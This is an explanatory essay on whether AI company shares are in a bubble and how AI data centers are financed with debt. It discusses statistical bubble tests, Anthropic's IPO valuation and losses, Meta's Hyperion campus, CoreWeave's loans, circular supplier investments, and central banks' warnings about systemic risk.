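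Bankruptcies would provide another comparison. If new owners took over failed data centers and kept them full, the debts were probably the main problem. If the buildings stayed empty, the investment itself was probably a mistake. A fair comparison would also check whether customers paid enough to cover the original construction cost, not just the lower price the new owners paid.

The Fed's rate rise in September 2026, with inflation still high, may provide an earlier test. On Minsky's account, borrowers with floating rates or loans due soon should get into trouble first, even if their data centers are finished and busy. On the Austrian account, companies should abandon projects far from completion, including some they were funding themselves. Unfinished projects often depend on new loans too, so the test would have to compare projects at the same stage of construction but with different amounts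 of debt.

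## Are AI shares overpriced?

Between June and mid-November 2026, the companies that supply the AI industry lost about $4.2 trillion in market value. The fall does not prove that their earlier prices were too high, because investors may have received bad news. The lower prices could also still be too high. Economists have looked for evidence of a bubble in past prices and estimated what AI companies would need to earn to justify their valuations.

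### How to test for explosive prices

Statistical tests for bubbles look for the accelerating growth that a rational bubble needs to survive. In their simplest form they estimate

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where xₜ is today's price, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's, μ is a constant and uₜ is a random shock. If δ is below 1, shocks fade and the price drifts back toward an average. If δ is exactly 1, the price has a "unit root", which means that shocks neither fade nor grow. Share prices behave roughly like this in normal times. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive. With μ at zero and δ at 1.01, a $100 share gains $1 on the first day, on average. After about 100 days it reaches $270 and gains $2.70 a day.

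Economists usually run unit-root tests to find out whether δ is below 1, so they look for unusually low values of the test statistic. Researchers testing for bubbles use a "right-tailed" version and look for values so high that a price with a unit root would rarely produce them. To date a bubble, they repeat the test each day with one more day of data. The bubble starts when the statistic rises above a threshold and ends when it falls below the threshold.

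Volatility can cause false alarms. AI shares move sharply on earnings announcements and product news, and a run of large random moves can look like acceleration if the test assumes constant volatility.

### Twelve companies

In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) designed a test that allows volatility to change over time. They simulated prices with a unit root and changing volatility, then set the threshold for the start of a bubble so that about 10% of the simulations exceeded it. They set a separate threshold for the end, because prices behave differently after an explosive phase. To screen out brief spikes, they counted a bubble as started only if the test statistic stayed above the first threshold for about two months, and as ended only if it stayed below the second for one month.

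They applied the test to the daily share prices of six large technology companies and six makers of chips and other AI infrastructure.

| Company | Explosive period |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 – March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January – August 2024 |
| TSMC, which manufactures advanced AI chips | From September 2025, still under way when the data ended in 2026 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still under way |
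| Micron, which makes memory chips | From October 2025, still under way |
| Meta, Palantir, Broadcom, ASML | Short-lived |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | None sustained |

The dates for Nvidia come from the paper's charts, but its text gives November 2023 to September 2024. An explosive period can end without a crash in the price. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, which was after the supposed bubble had ended.

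The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Sarkar and Wells classified six of the twelve shares as explosive over 2022–2026 as a whole, but with a 10% threshold, about one of the twelve would qualify by chance. Only Micron's 95% confidence interval for δ lay entirely above 1. In simulations, the test also missed more than a third of the bubbles that began halfway through the data.

They found no explosive period between 2020 and 2026 in the Nasdaq index, which is heavy in technology shares. An older test that assumes constant volatility gave much more alarming results for individual companies. It classified 11 of the 12 shares as explosive in 2022–2026, but it also classified 10 of the 11 it could examine as explosive in 2018–2020, before ChatGPT existed.

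Other researchers disagree about the index. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the market and in all of the seven largest technology shares except Apple. *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), a later paper by the same economists, reported clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. Whether the market as a whole counts as explosive therefore depends partly on the choice of test.

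### Explosive growth without a bubble

Even a perfect test for acceleration could not identify a bubble on its own, because fundamental value can accelerate too. Suppose a company will make a single payment of $100 in ten years. At a required return of 8%, it is worth about $46 today, $50 next year and $54 the year after. Its value grows by 8% a year, the same rate at which a rational bubble would grow.

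Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated share prices in an economy where a new technology raises dividend growth for a while and then matures. The simulations contained no bubbles. A bubble test that central banks use to monitor markets should have raised a false alarm in 5% of them, but it did so in 93% when applied to share prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

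They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. Using data from before each boom, they estimated how share prices moved with productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents. They subtracted the prices this relationship predicted and tested whether the remainder grew explosively. In the dot-com boom, it did so from December 1999 to March 2000. In the AI rally of 2020–2025, they found no explosive growth in the remainder for the index, although Tesla and Apple individually showed some signs of it.

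This method is more reliable when it finds a bubble than when it does not. High share prices can fund more technology investment and patents, so subtracting the effect of technology may also subtract part of a bubble. Chen and colleagues therefore say their result limits how much unexplained acceleration there could be but does not rule out speculation. They also found that the relationship between prices and technology changed over time, which makes the subtraction less accurate.

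None of these tests would detect a share that is consistently overpriced. If optimists keep a price 30% above fundamental value for years, the price need not accelerate.

### Different parts of the market

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* argues that a single verdict on all AI companies would be misleading. It divides the market into layers: chips, cloud computing, data centers and power, developers of large models, application software, AI agents, and startups funded by venture capital.

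According to the paper, the largest listed infrastructure companies are the best supported by fundamentals. Nvidia, for example, had revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centers. The paper describes pricing as bubble-like for privately owned model developers with high valuations, application companies with thin profits, speculative data-center projects, and any asset whose value depends mainly on productivity gains far in the future.

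To check such judgments, the paper proposes combining five kinds of evidence: how much of a company's business depends on AI, its fundamental value, the pattern of its share price, hype and sales of new shares, and whether its capital spending is likely to pay off. One measure is "residual exuberance", the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of estimated fundamental value. A price of $130 against an estimate of $100 gives about 0.26. The paper doesn't run these tests, so its verdicts are informed judgments based on published figures.

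The layers also depend on one another. Nvidia earns its revenue by selling chips to cloud companies, developers and data-center owners. If investors have overvalued those customers and later stop funding them, Nvidia's earnings will fall. Strong earnings at a chip maker are therefore only partial evidence that its share price is sound.

### Anthropic's share sale

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to list its shares, which gave it a public market price. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion (Marketplace, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*, 2026), breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares, sold at $83, opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).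 They gained 17% on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading at about $1.76 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares, which fits the reported value of $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price. The lower figure may leave out some types of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners, that otherwise carry the same rights as the shares on sale to the public, so a full valuation should include them.

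The public bought only about 5% of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for all of it, as in Edward Miller's theory. Listing makes short selling possible, but short sellers must first find shares to borrow, and few were trading.

### Revenue, losses and cash

Early reports of Anthropic's third-quarter results differ from the final ones. In late October, Mowshowitz cited revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. On November 2, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added results for the full quarter. Nolan (2026) reports the amended figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

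| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It spent $5 billion on this, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The adjusted margin leaves out that charge and the cost of paying staff in shares. Investors should be wary of the second omission, because issuing new shares to staff reduces existing shareholders' stakes in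 the company.

Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it came from the rise in the company's own value, because Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose a company sells a note for $100 that converts into ten shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30 each, the note is worth $300. The company records the $200 increase in what it owes as a loss, although it has paid out no cash.

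According to Global Rift, $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion that Anthropic lost in the first half of the year was a charge of this kind. Its operating loss for the half was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice. Conversion leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and a valuation that counts the new shares already reflects this. Deducting the accounting loss as well would count the dilution twice.

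Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports a similar gap in OpenAI's accounts, between an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. But the operating loss alone exceeded OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, which is also an investor in the company.

Anthropic has plenty of money for now. Mowshowitz calculated from the original filing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Nolan puts the total at $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line.

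It has promised to spend far more, about $895.4 billion according to the amended filing, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Global Rift cites reports that about half of this falls due by 2030, and that the company could not cancel roughly 80% of an earlier, smaller total. The company will still face these costs if revenue disappoints, so shareholders bear more risk than its large cash balance suggests.

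### What the price requires

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year. A value of $1.76 trillion is about 26 times that. Nvidia, which was already highly profitable, was worth $4.49 trillion in March, about 14 times the annual pace of its $81.6 billion quarter.

Whether 26 times revenue is too much depends on growth, profit margins and the return investors require. In a simple calculation, Anthropic pays shareholders nothing for ten years, then pays out cash that grows by 4% a year forever. Investors who require 8% a year need the company to be worth $1.76 trillion × 1.08¹⁰, or $3.8 trillion, in ten years. Its value then will be the eleventh year's cash divided by (0.08 − 0.04), so that cash needs to be $152 billion. Investors who require 12% need a value of $5.47 trillion and cash of $437 billion.

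The table shows how much revenue that would take in the eleventh year, with the average yearly growth from $68 billion in brackets.

| Cash left from each $100 of revenue | Investors require 8% | Investors require 12% |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $1,013 billion (28%) | $2,915 billion (41%) |
| $25 | $608 billion (22%) | $1,749 billion (34%) |
| $40 | $380 billion (17%) | $1,093 billion (29%) |

The calculation leaves out Anthropic's existing cash, which would lower these figures by around a tenth, and any new shares the company issues, which would raise them. The figures would also be lower if Anthropic paid out cash to investors earlier.

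Growth of 34% a year for 11 years would be extraordinary for a company this large, but Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone. At that quarterly rate, revenue would reach an annual pace of $608 billion in about a year and a half. The valuation therefore depends on how quickly growth slows, and growth had just fallen from 144% to 47% in a single quarter.

Analysts who expect rapid growth to end sooner calculate that a company needs more revenue earlier to justify its valuation. PitchBook (2026) examined the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic received in a funding round in late May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). PitchBook estimated that, to justify this valuation, Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. That margin means $40–50 would be left from every $100 of revenue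 after the direct costs of providing its services. If the margin fell below 35%, fair value would drop by 70–81%.

Scaling up the revenue requirement in proportion to the price at the first close raises it to roughly $630–820 billion in 2030. To meet it, revenue would have to grow by about 74–86% a year from its third-quarter pace.

Anthropic's price also rose faster than its sales. In late May the company was valued at about 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. At the first close it was valued at 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, even though growth had slowed and margins had narrowed. Some of the increase may be justified because listed shares are easier to sell than private ones, but justifying the rest requires more optimism about the distant future.

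### "Stretched", or "not obviously detached from reality"?

In late November, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is less worried. According to his later summary in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026), published two weeks after his original post of November 15, he argued that share prices are "not obviously detached from reality" and that a fall as large as the dot-com crash is unlikely. He points out that much of the AI build-out rests on real revenue growth, not just forecasts.

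Furman also gives reasons for concern. Share valuations are higher than in 2007, before the last financial crisis. The five biggest spenders on AI used 95% of the cash from their operations for capital spending over the latest four quarters, up from about half in 2024.

These views are closer than they sound, because a price can look high by historical standards and still turn out to be right if the profits arrive, and the Bank made its concern conditional on those profits. The views differ more clearly on how far prices might fall. About half of the steep industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues studied ended in a crash, which gives some reason to doubt Furman's reassurance. But not every AI share has risen fast enough to meet their definition of a boom.

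Furman gave both sides of the argument in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation published the day before that post. The case for a bubble is that customers can easily switch developers. A user who finds Claude too expensive can ask Claude how to move to ChatGPT. For many tasks, an older, cheaper model is good enough. If so, developers may never earn the high margins in the bottom row of the table. Anthropic's amended filing offers some support for this concern, since price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

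Furman recalled calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made far fewer cars. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. One example is little evidence of how often such judgments are wrong, but it shows why a high price relative to current sales is not enough to establish a bubble.

His other argument is that even a small chance of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" could justify its valuation. Investors who require a 12% annual return need the company's expected value in ten years to be $5.47 trillion. A 25% chance of $20 trillion and a 75% chance of about $620 billion would produce that expected value. Most investors who bought at a fair price would still lose money in three cases out of four, and the loss would look much like a burst bubble.

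In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That process could produce the enormous growth that would justify the share price, but many safety researchers fear it.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman that AI is "probably a bubble", because spending has exceeded any plausible forecast of earnings. Krugman was less certain. He recalled that the companies that spent the most in the dot-com boom captured little of the benefit, but he saw none of the popular enthusiasm of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sports. Nine days later, with AI shares falling, he was more confident that AI was a bubble, though less confident than he had been about housing 20 years earlier (Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*).

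The fall in share prices does not show whether AI shares are overpriced. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*, described a sudden drop in the Nasdaq in early June, but the Nasdaq Composite index did not peak until October 6. By November 1 it was down 8%, according to Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, far less than the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. One of their warning signs, heavy selling of new shares, may be present, since two record share sales took place within six months. The match is loose, though, because Greenwood and colleagues counted how many companies sold shares, not how much money they raised.

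### What interest rates imply

Raising the required return from 8% to 12% nearly triples the revenue Anthropic needs. That return is compensation for risk plus the interest rate on safe loans. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that safe interest rates also reflect what investors expect from AI.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they reason that people who expect to be much richer soon have less need to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should push up the real interest rate. In a standard model,

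real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where growth means growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people become richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 20% gives 21%. Growth of 2% with a 10% yearly chance of extinction gives 13%.

Actual rates are not close to the last two figures. If investors expect inflation of 2.5–3.5%, the US government's ten-year borrowing rate of about 4.7% is a real rate of about 1–2%. Chow and colleagues found that real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. They took low long-term rates as a sign that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. Many economists seem to agree. In a February 2026 poll described in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% expected AI to have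 a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate (r-star).

Low rates could also have other explanations. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains go to a few owners, ordinary savers will not expect to become much richer. Bond investors may also be wrong, and anyone who bets against them could wait years to be proved right.

An AI company can become very profitable without transforming the economy, so low interest rates do not show that AI shares are overpriced. Even if investors required a 12% return, Anthropic would need to generate $437 billion in cash a year, less than 2% of current American GDP. It could take much of that from other companies, or from wages that its customers no longer pay.

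The interest-rate argument is stronger against investors who justify today's prices by predicting explosive growth across the whole economy. If growth reached 20% a year, the real interest rate in the model would be about 21%, and $100 paid in ten years would be worth about $15 today, compared with $46 at 8%. AI profits would then have to be about three times as large to support the same share price.

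## How AI data centers are financed with debt

If AI succeeds, a shareholder's potential gain from an AI company is unlimited, but a lender gets back only the loan and the interest. Lenders therefore care more about whether a borrower will have the cash to make each payment than about how large the industry might become. Their judgment matters more now that the biggest builders of data centers are spending nearly all the cash they earn.

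### From cash to borrowing

*Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), reports that annual capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would for the first time be more than the cash the companies' operations generate (their operating cash flow). Furman finds that as this spending rose from about half of operating cash flow to 95%, the share funded by new borrowing grew from about 9% in 2024 to about a third in the year to mid-2026. The companies began to borrow heavily before their spending reached 100% of operating cash flow because they also need cash for dividends, share buybacks and other uses.

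Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus that draws 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of that. The planned American projects would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railroad or highway booms took.

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 vary, probably because they count different things. The Bank of England's forecast of more than $305 billion covers only bonds issued by hyperscalers. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of nearly $570 billion in AI-related debt worldwide, more than double the 2025 figure. *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts AI-linked borrowing at more than $800 billion.

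Company accounts also leave out much of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the rating agency Moody's found they had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a growing reliance on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals. The BIS has called such deals "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt but mostly stay out of the accounts of the company that uses the data center.

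### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is building Hyperion, a data-center campus of about 2 gigawatts, in Louisiana. Van Nieuwerburgh describes its financing as a four-step process.

1. Meta, which had owned the whole project, sold 80% of it to funds managed by the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%.
2. In October 2025, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet borrowed $27 billion at 6.58% to pay for construction. The rating agency S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.
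3. Meta agreed to rent the entire campus under five successive four-year leases. The first starts in 2029, when the campus should open, and the last ends in 2049, when the debt matures.
4. Lenders wanted a longer commitment than four years, so Meta guaranteed the campus's value. It can leave all or part of the campus whenever a lease comes up for renewal. The owners then put that part up for sale, and if it sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

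For example, if the agreed minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion. Meta would be most likely to leave when it needed less computing power. Other companies might need less then too, so the sale price would probably be low when the guarantee applied.

The $27 billion of debt equals about 90% of the project's $30 billion value, so a fall of about 10% in that value would wipe out the owners' investment. At the end of 2025, Meta's own debt was only 25% of its capital, measured by book value. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates costs that would put a fully equipped 2-gigawatt campus at about $82 billion. The $30 billion therefore probably pays for the buildings and power supply but not most of the chips, which is reassuring for the lenders because buildings last longer than chips.

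Meta's balance sheet includes neither the future leases nor the guarantee, although Meta is certain to pay for one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this arrangement costs at least one percentage point more than ordinary Meta bonds would have, or more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta pays through higher rent. Some of that money buys the freedom to leave, which is valuable when technology changes quickly. But Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the main benefit is a higher share price, because investors value Meta more like a software company than an owner of infrastructure. If so, Meta is behaving like the managers in Stein's model who accept a real cost to raise the share price.

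In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Schmedders (2026) cites Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $1.12 in available cash for every $1 due on the debt. If the vehicle repaid the $27 billion in equal yearly payments from 2029 to 2049, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year and have about $2.8 billion to pay it with, which would make it a hedge borrower in Minsky's terms. An 11% fall in its income would use up the margin.

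The label is debatable for two reasons. Until 2029, the campus earns no rent, so the vehicle looks like a Ponzi borrower, as do the borrowers behind most unfinished data centers. After 2029, the vehicle's income depends entirely on Meta, so the safety of its debt depends on Meta keeping its promises.

S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative on October 30, 2026. It expected Meta's operations to bring in $71 billion less than its capital spending in 2027, according to *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), an analysis of American AI finance by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. S&P then lowered its outlook on Hyperion's debt and on $12.5 billion of bonds for another Meta campus, in El Paso, Texas. Both depended on Meta as the tenant, so buying both would not have protected an investor against trouble at Meta.

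### CoreWeave

The neocloud CoreWeave has no older business to pay for its data centers. It borrows against the chips and its customers' contracts to rent computing power, then uses the customers' payments to service the loans. Repayment therefore depends largely on the customers, above all Microsoft, which Schmedders says supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. If the company borrowed $1 billion at 7% and repaid it in equal installments over six years, it would owe about $210 million a year. A four-year contract that brought in $250 million a year after running costs would cover those payments while it lasted, but CoreWeave would still owe about $379 million when the contract ended. If what the chips could earn had fallen by 30% a year in the meantime, they would bring in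 about $60 million in the fifth year and $42 million in the sixth.

CoreWeave would be a hedge borrower for four years, able to pay both interest and principal from its income. In the fifth year, it could pay the interest of about $27 million but not the principal, so it would become a speculative borrower. Few lenders would want to refinance a loan secured by chips that had lost most of their earning power. If computing power stayed scarce, though, the old chips might earn enough to repay the loan.

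Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032, which protects lenders if one customer leaves. The agreement protects them less in a general slump, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling.

CoreWeave also has unsecured bonds, which give their holders no claim on particular chips or contracts. Furman reports that the company issued some of them at 9.6% interest and that they now yield about 15%. A five-year bond that paid 9.6% would have to sell for about 82 cents on the dollar to yield 15%. CoreWeave would have to offer a similar yield on new unsecured bonds, which would add about $54 million in annual interest for each $1 billion it refinanced.

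*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts the interest rate on CoreWeave's contract-backed debt at only about 7%. Lenders seem fairly confident that existing customers will pay, but much less confident about data centers without customers yet. CoreWeave as a whole is probably a speculative borrower, because its growth depends on new loans. If it could stop expanding and repay its debts from existing contracts, it would be closer to a hedge borrower. If it had to refinance much of its debt at 15%, it might be unable to cover even the interest.

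### Suppliers that finance their customers

CoreWeave buys its chips from Nvidia, which is also one of its shareholders. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) measured how common such ties are among 1,246 AI companies, from chip makers to application developers. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of the investment in these companies, by value, came from other AI companies.

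That figure includes investments in companies that the investor does no business with. The study counted a relationship as circular only if one company also supplied the other at some point in the same five years. Circular relationships accounted for 46.4% of the value of deals between AI companies, or about a quarter of all investment in the sample (0.552 × 0.464 ≈ 0.26). They accounted for only 16.1% of the number of deals between AI companies, so the circular deals were much larger than average. In most circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

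Suppliers' own money may account for less than a quarter, because if Nvidia put $1 billion into a $20 billion funding round, the study would count all $20 billion. But the study also leaves out other kinds of support. Minevich reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a campus in Ohio for OpenAI, one of its customers. That guarantee would not appear in data on investment deals.

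Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier may have good reasons to finance a customer. The supplier can see how much the customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, so it may judge the risk better than a bank could. A cloud company may also invest in a chip designer to secure its supply of chips.

Investors risk overvaluing the supplier's sales. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for a stake in a developer, which spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports a $7 billion profit, although it has $3 billion less cash and a stake of uncertain value. If the developer fails, the chip maker has lost only $3 billion in cash. But if shareholders had expected the $7 billion to recur every year and valued the company at 25 times its profit, the deal could have added $175 billion to its market value, which they could then lose.

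### Developers' promises to buy computing power

Frontier developers have relatively little conventional debt, but their contracts commit them to years of payments. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have financed large data centers on their own. Instead, they rent capacity from hyperscalers and in effect use the hyperscalers' ability to borrow.

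Oracle is borrowing heavily to build data centers for OpenAI. According to Furman, a credit default swap on Oracle, which insures a lender against default, costs about 3% of the insured amount a year, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. Some of that increase probably reflects doubts about OpenAI, which lowered its latest fundraising target in October.

Anthropic's commitments to spend $895.4 billion are not the same as debt. Yicai points out that the total includes leases that have not yet started. Anthropic will also receive computing power for its money. If its business shrank, it might be able to rent some of that computing power out, though probably at a loss.

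The payments are still a heavy burden. If about half of the total falls due by 2030, as Global Rift reported, Anthropic will have to pay around $105 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. That pace had risen by almost half in one quarter, so Anthropic's revenue could reach $105 billion a year soon. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. If they cut back, which they can do immediately, Anthropic would still owe the payments.

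Anthropic warns in its filing that breaching some of its commercial contracts could trigger cross-default clauses, which would let its lenders demand early repayment of their loans. A missed payment or a dispute over data-center rent might therefore force Anthropic to repay its bank loans early.

The suppliers in turn depend on Anthropic. The neocloud Nscale signed a contract to provide Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of computing services. In September, Nscale disclosed that it did not yet have firm commitments for the loans it needed to fulfill the contract. If lenders refuse, Nscale cannot build the data centers, and Anthropic will have to find capacity elsewhere.

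In October, four financial firms announced a $63 billion plan to buy Broadcom chips for Anthropic through a new vehicle. As in the smaller deal in June, Broadcom promised to support the value of the chips. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* compares Broadcom's role in the June deal to that of the bond insurers before the 2008 crisis, whose guarantees were weakest when investors needed them most. Most of those insurers had no other large business, but Broadcom also earns money from products unrelated to AI.

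The International Monetary Fund examined 14 connected AI deals in October, according to Yicai. They involved about $300 billion of share investments, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The lenders are relying on that revenue, but much of it can arrive only if the customers of a few developers keep increasing their spending.

### Could an AI bust cause a financial crisis?

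Schmedders reports that the European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that AI debt was linking parts of the financial system together. If investors lost confidence, several kinds of investment could lose value at once, and new projects would be harder to fund. The Bank of England warned the same month that AI financing had become more complex, circular and opaque, which would make it easier for financial problems to spread.

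In its annual report in June, the BIS compared AI to earlier investment booms that ended in recession (Fortune, 2026). It also listed circular deals and the poorly disclosed use of assets as loan collateral among the dangers, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026). In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had judged the risks to financial stability moderate.

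The research company Gartner estimates that American AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but expects them to earn less than $3.6 trillion, a shortfall of $4.9 trillion. The required revenue includes profit for the owners, who would lose money before lenders did, so the shortfall is not a forecast of unpaid debt. Its size also depends on how much companies build. Even so, a shortfall of more than half the required revenue would probably be too large for the owners to absorb alone.

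Furman expects investors to lose a lot of money if AI disappoints, but thinks a crisis like that of 2008 is unlikely. He argues that financial crises begin with assets that everyone believes are safe. Before 2008, investors worried about house prices but trusted top-rated securities backed by mortgages, which financial firms used as collateral for overnight loans. When that trust collapsed, firms that had borrowed 30 or 40 times their own capital could not renew those loans. By contrast, lenders already charge the weakest AI companies very high interest rates. The large private credit funds owe only about $1 for each $1 of their own capital, and their debts do not fall due overnight.

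Suppose a fund owns only debt like Hyperion's, which equals 90% of the value of the data centers behind it. If half of the fund's money is borrowed, its lenders lose money only if the data centers lose more than 55% of their value. If the fund has borrowed $29 for every $1 of its own, its lenders lose money if the data centers lose more than 13%. High debt in the vehicles is therefore much less dangerous when the funds that lend to them have borrowed little.

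Banks, like private credit funds, lend to these projects. Xu's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* cites a podcast in which Van Nieuwerburgh said that structures like Hyperion had issued about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks held around half of it. Banks also lend to some of the private credit funds, so they may be exposed to the same project twice. Van Nieuwerburgh nevertheless thought it too early to call the risk systemic. Furman points out that banks have much more capital than they had in 2007, and that households have less debt relative to the size of the economy.

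Loans that outlast the chips carry a different risk from the overnight loans of 2008. A neocloud with a six-year loan doesn't have to renew it every day, so a sudden panic is less likely to bring it down. Its lenders could instead discover over several years that the chips will not earn enough to repay them. That would be costly, but banks and regulators would have more time to respond.

Schmedders describes how a slump could happen without any defaults. If a few large technology companies cut their spending plans, investors might mark down AI shares, data-center bonds and private loans at the same time, and lenders might then refuse to finance new projects. Furman's argument does not rule this out. Nervous lenders make hidden losses less likely, but they are also quicker to stop lending, so construction could collapse even if the banks stayed sound.

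### Do lenders still underprice the risk?

In Allen and Gale's theory, borrowers overpay for assets when lenders charge too little for the risk of default. The prices of AI debt roughly indicate how much risk lenders think they are taking. The table shows how likely default would have to be for expected losses to equal the extra interest or the cost of insuring against default, assuming lenders recover 40% of their money after a default.

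| Debt | Yearly price of the risk | Chance of default in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion bonds, when issued in 2025 | 2.25% above US government bonds | 3.75% | 17% |
| Oracle, default insurance in late 2026 | 3% | 5% | 23% |
| CoreWeave, default insurance in late 2026 | 12% | 20% | 67% |

The result for CoreWeave is close to the figure Minevich cites, a nearly 63% chance of default. These figures probably overstate the risk lenders expect, because investors want to be paid for bearing risk even when they think default is unlikely. Meta's guarantee should also let Hyperion's lenders recover more than 40% of what they are owed.

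Buyers of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now appear to take the danger into account. Lenders in general have also become more cautious. Rike and Buchanan report that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. The bond manager Pimco had large holdings of debt for a Meta data center and an Oracle data center, and sold about half of them before prices fell. The sales protected Pimco's clients but moved the risk to other investors.

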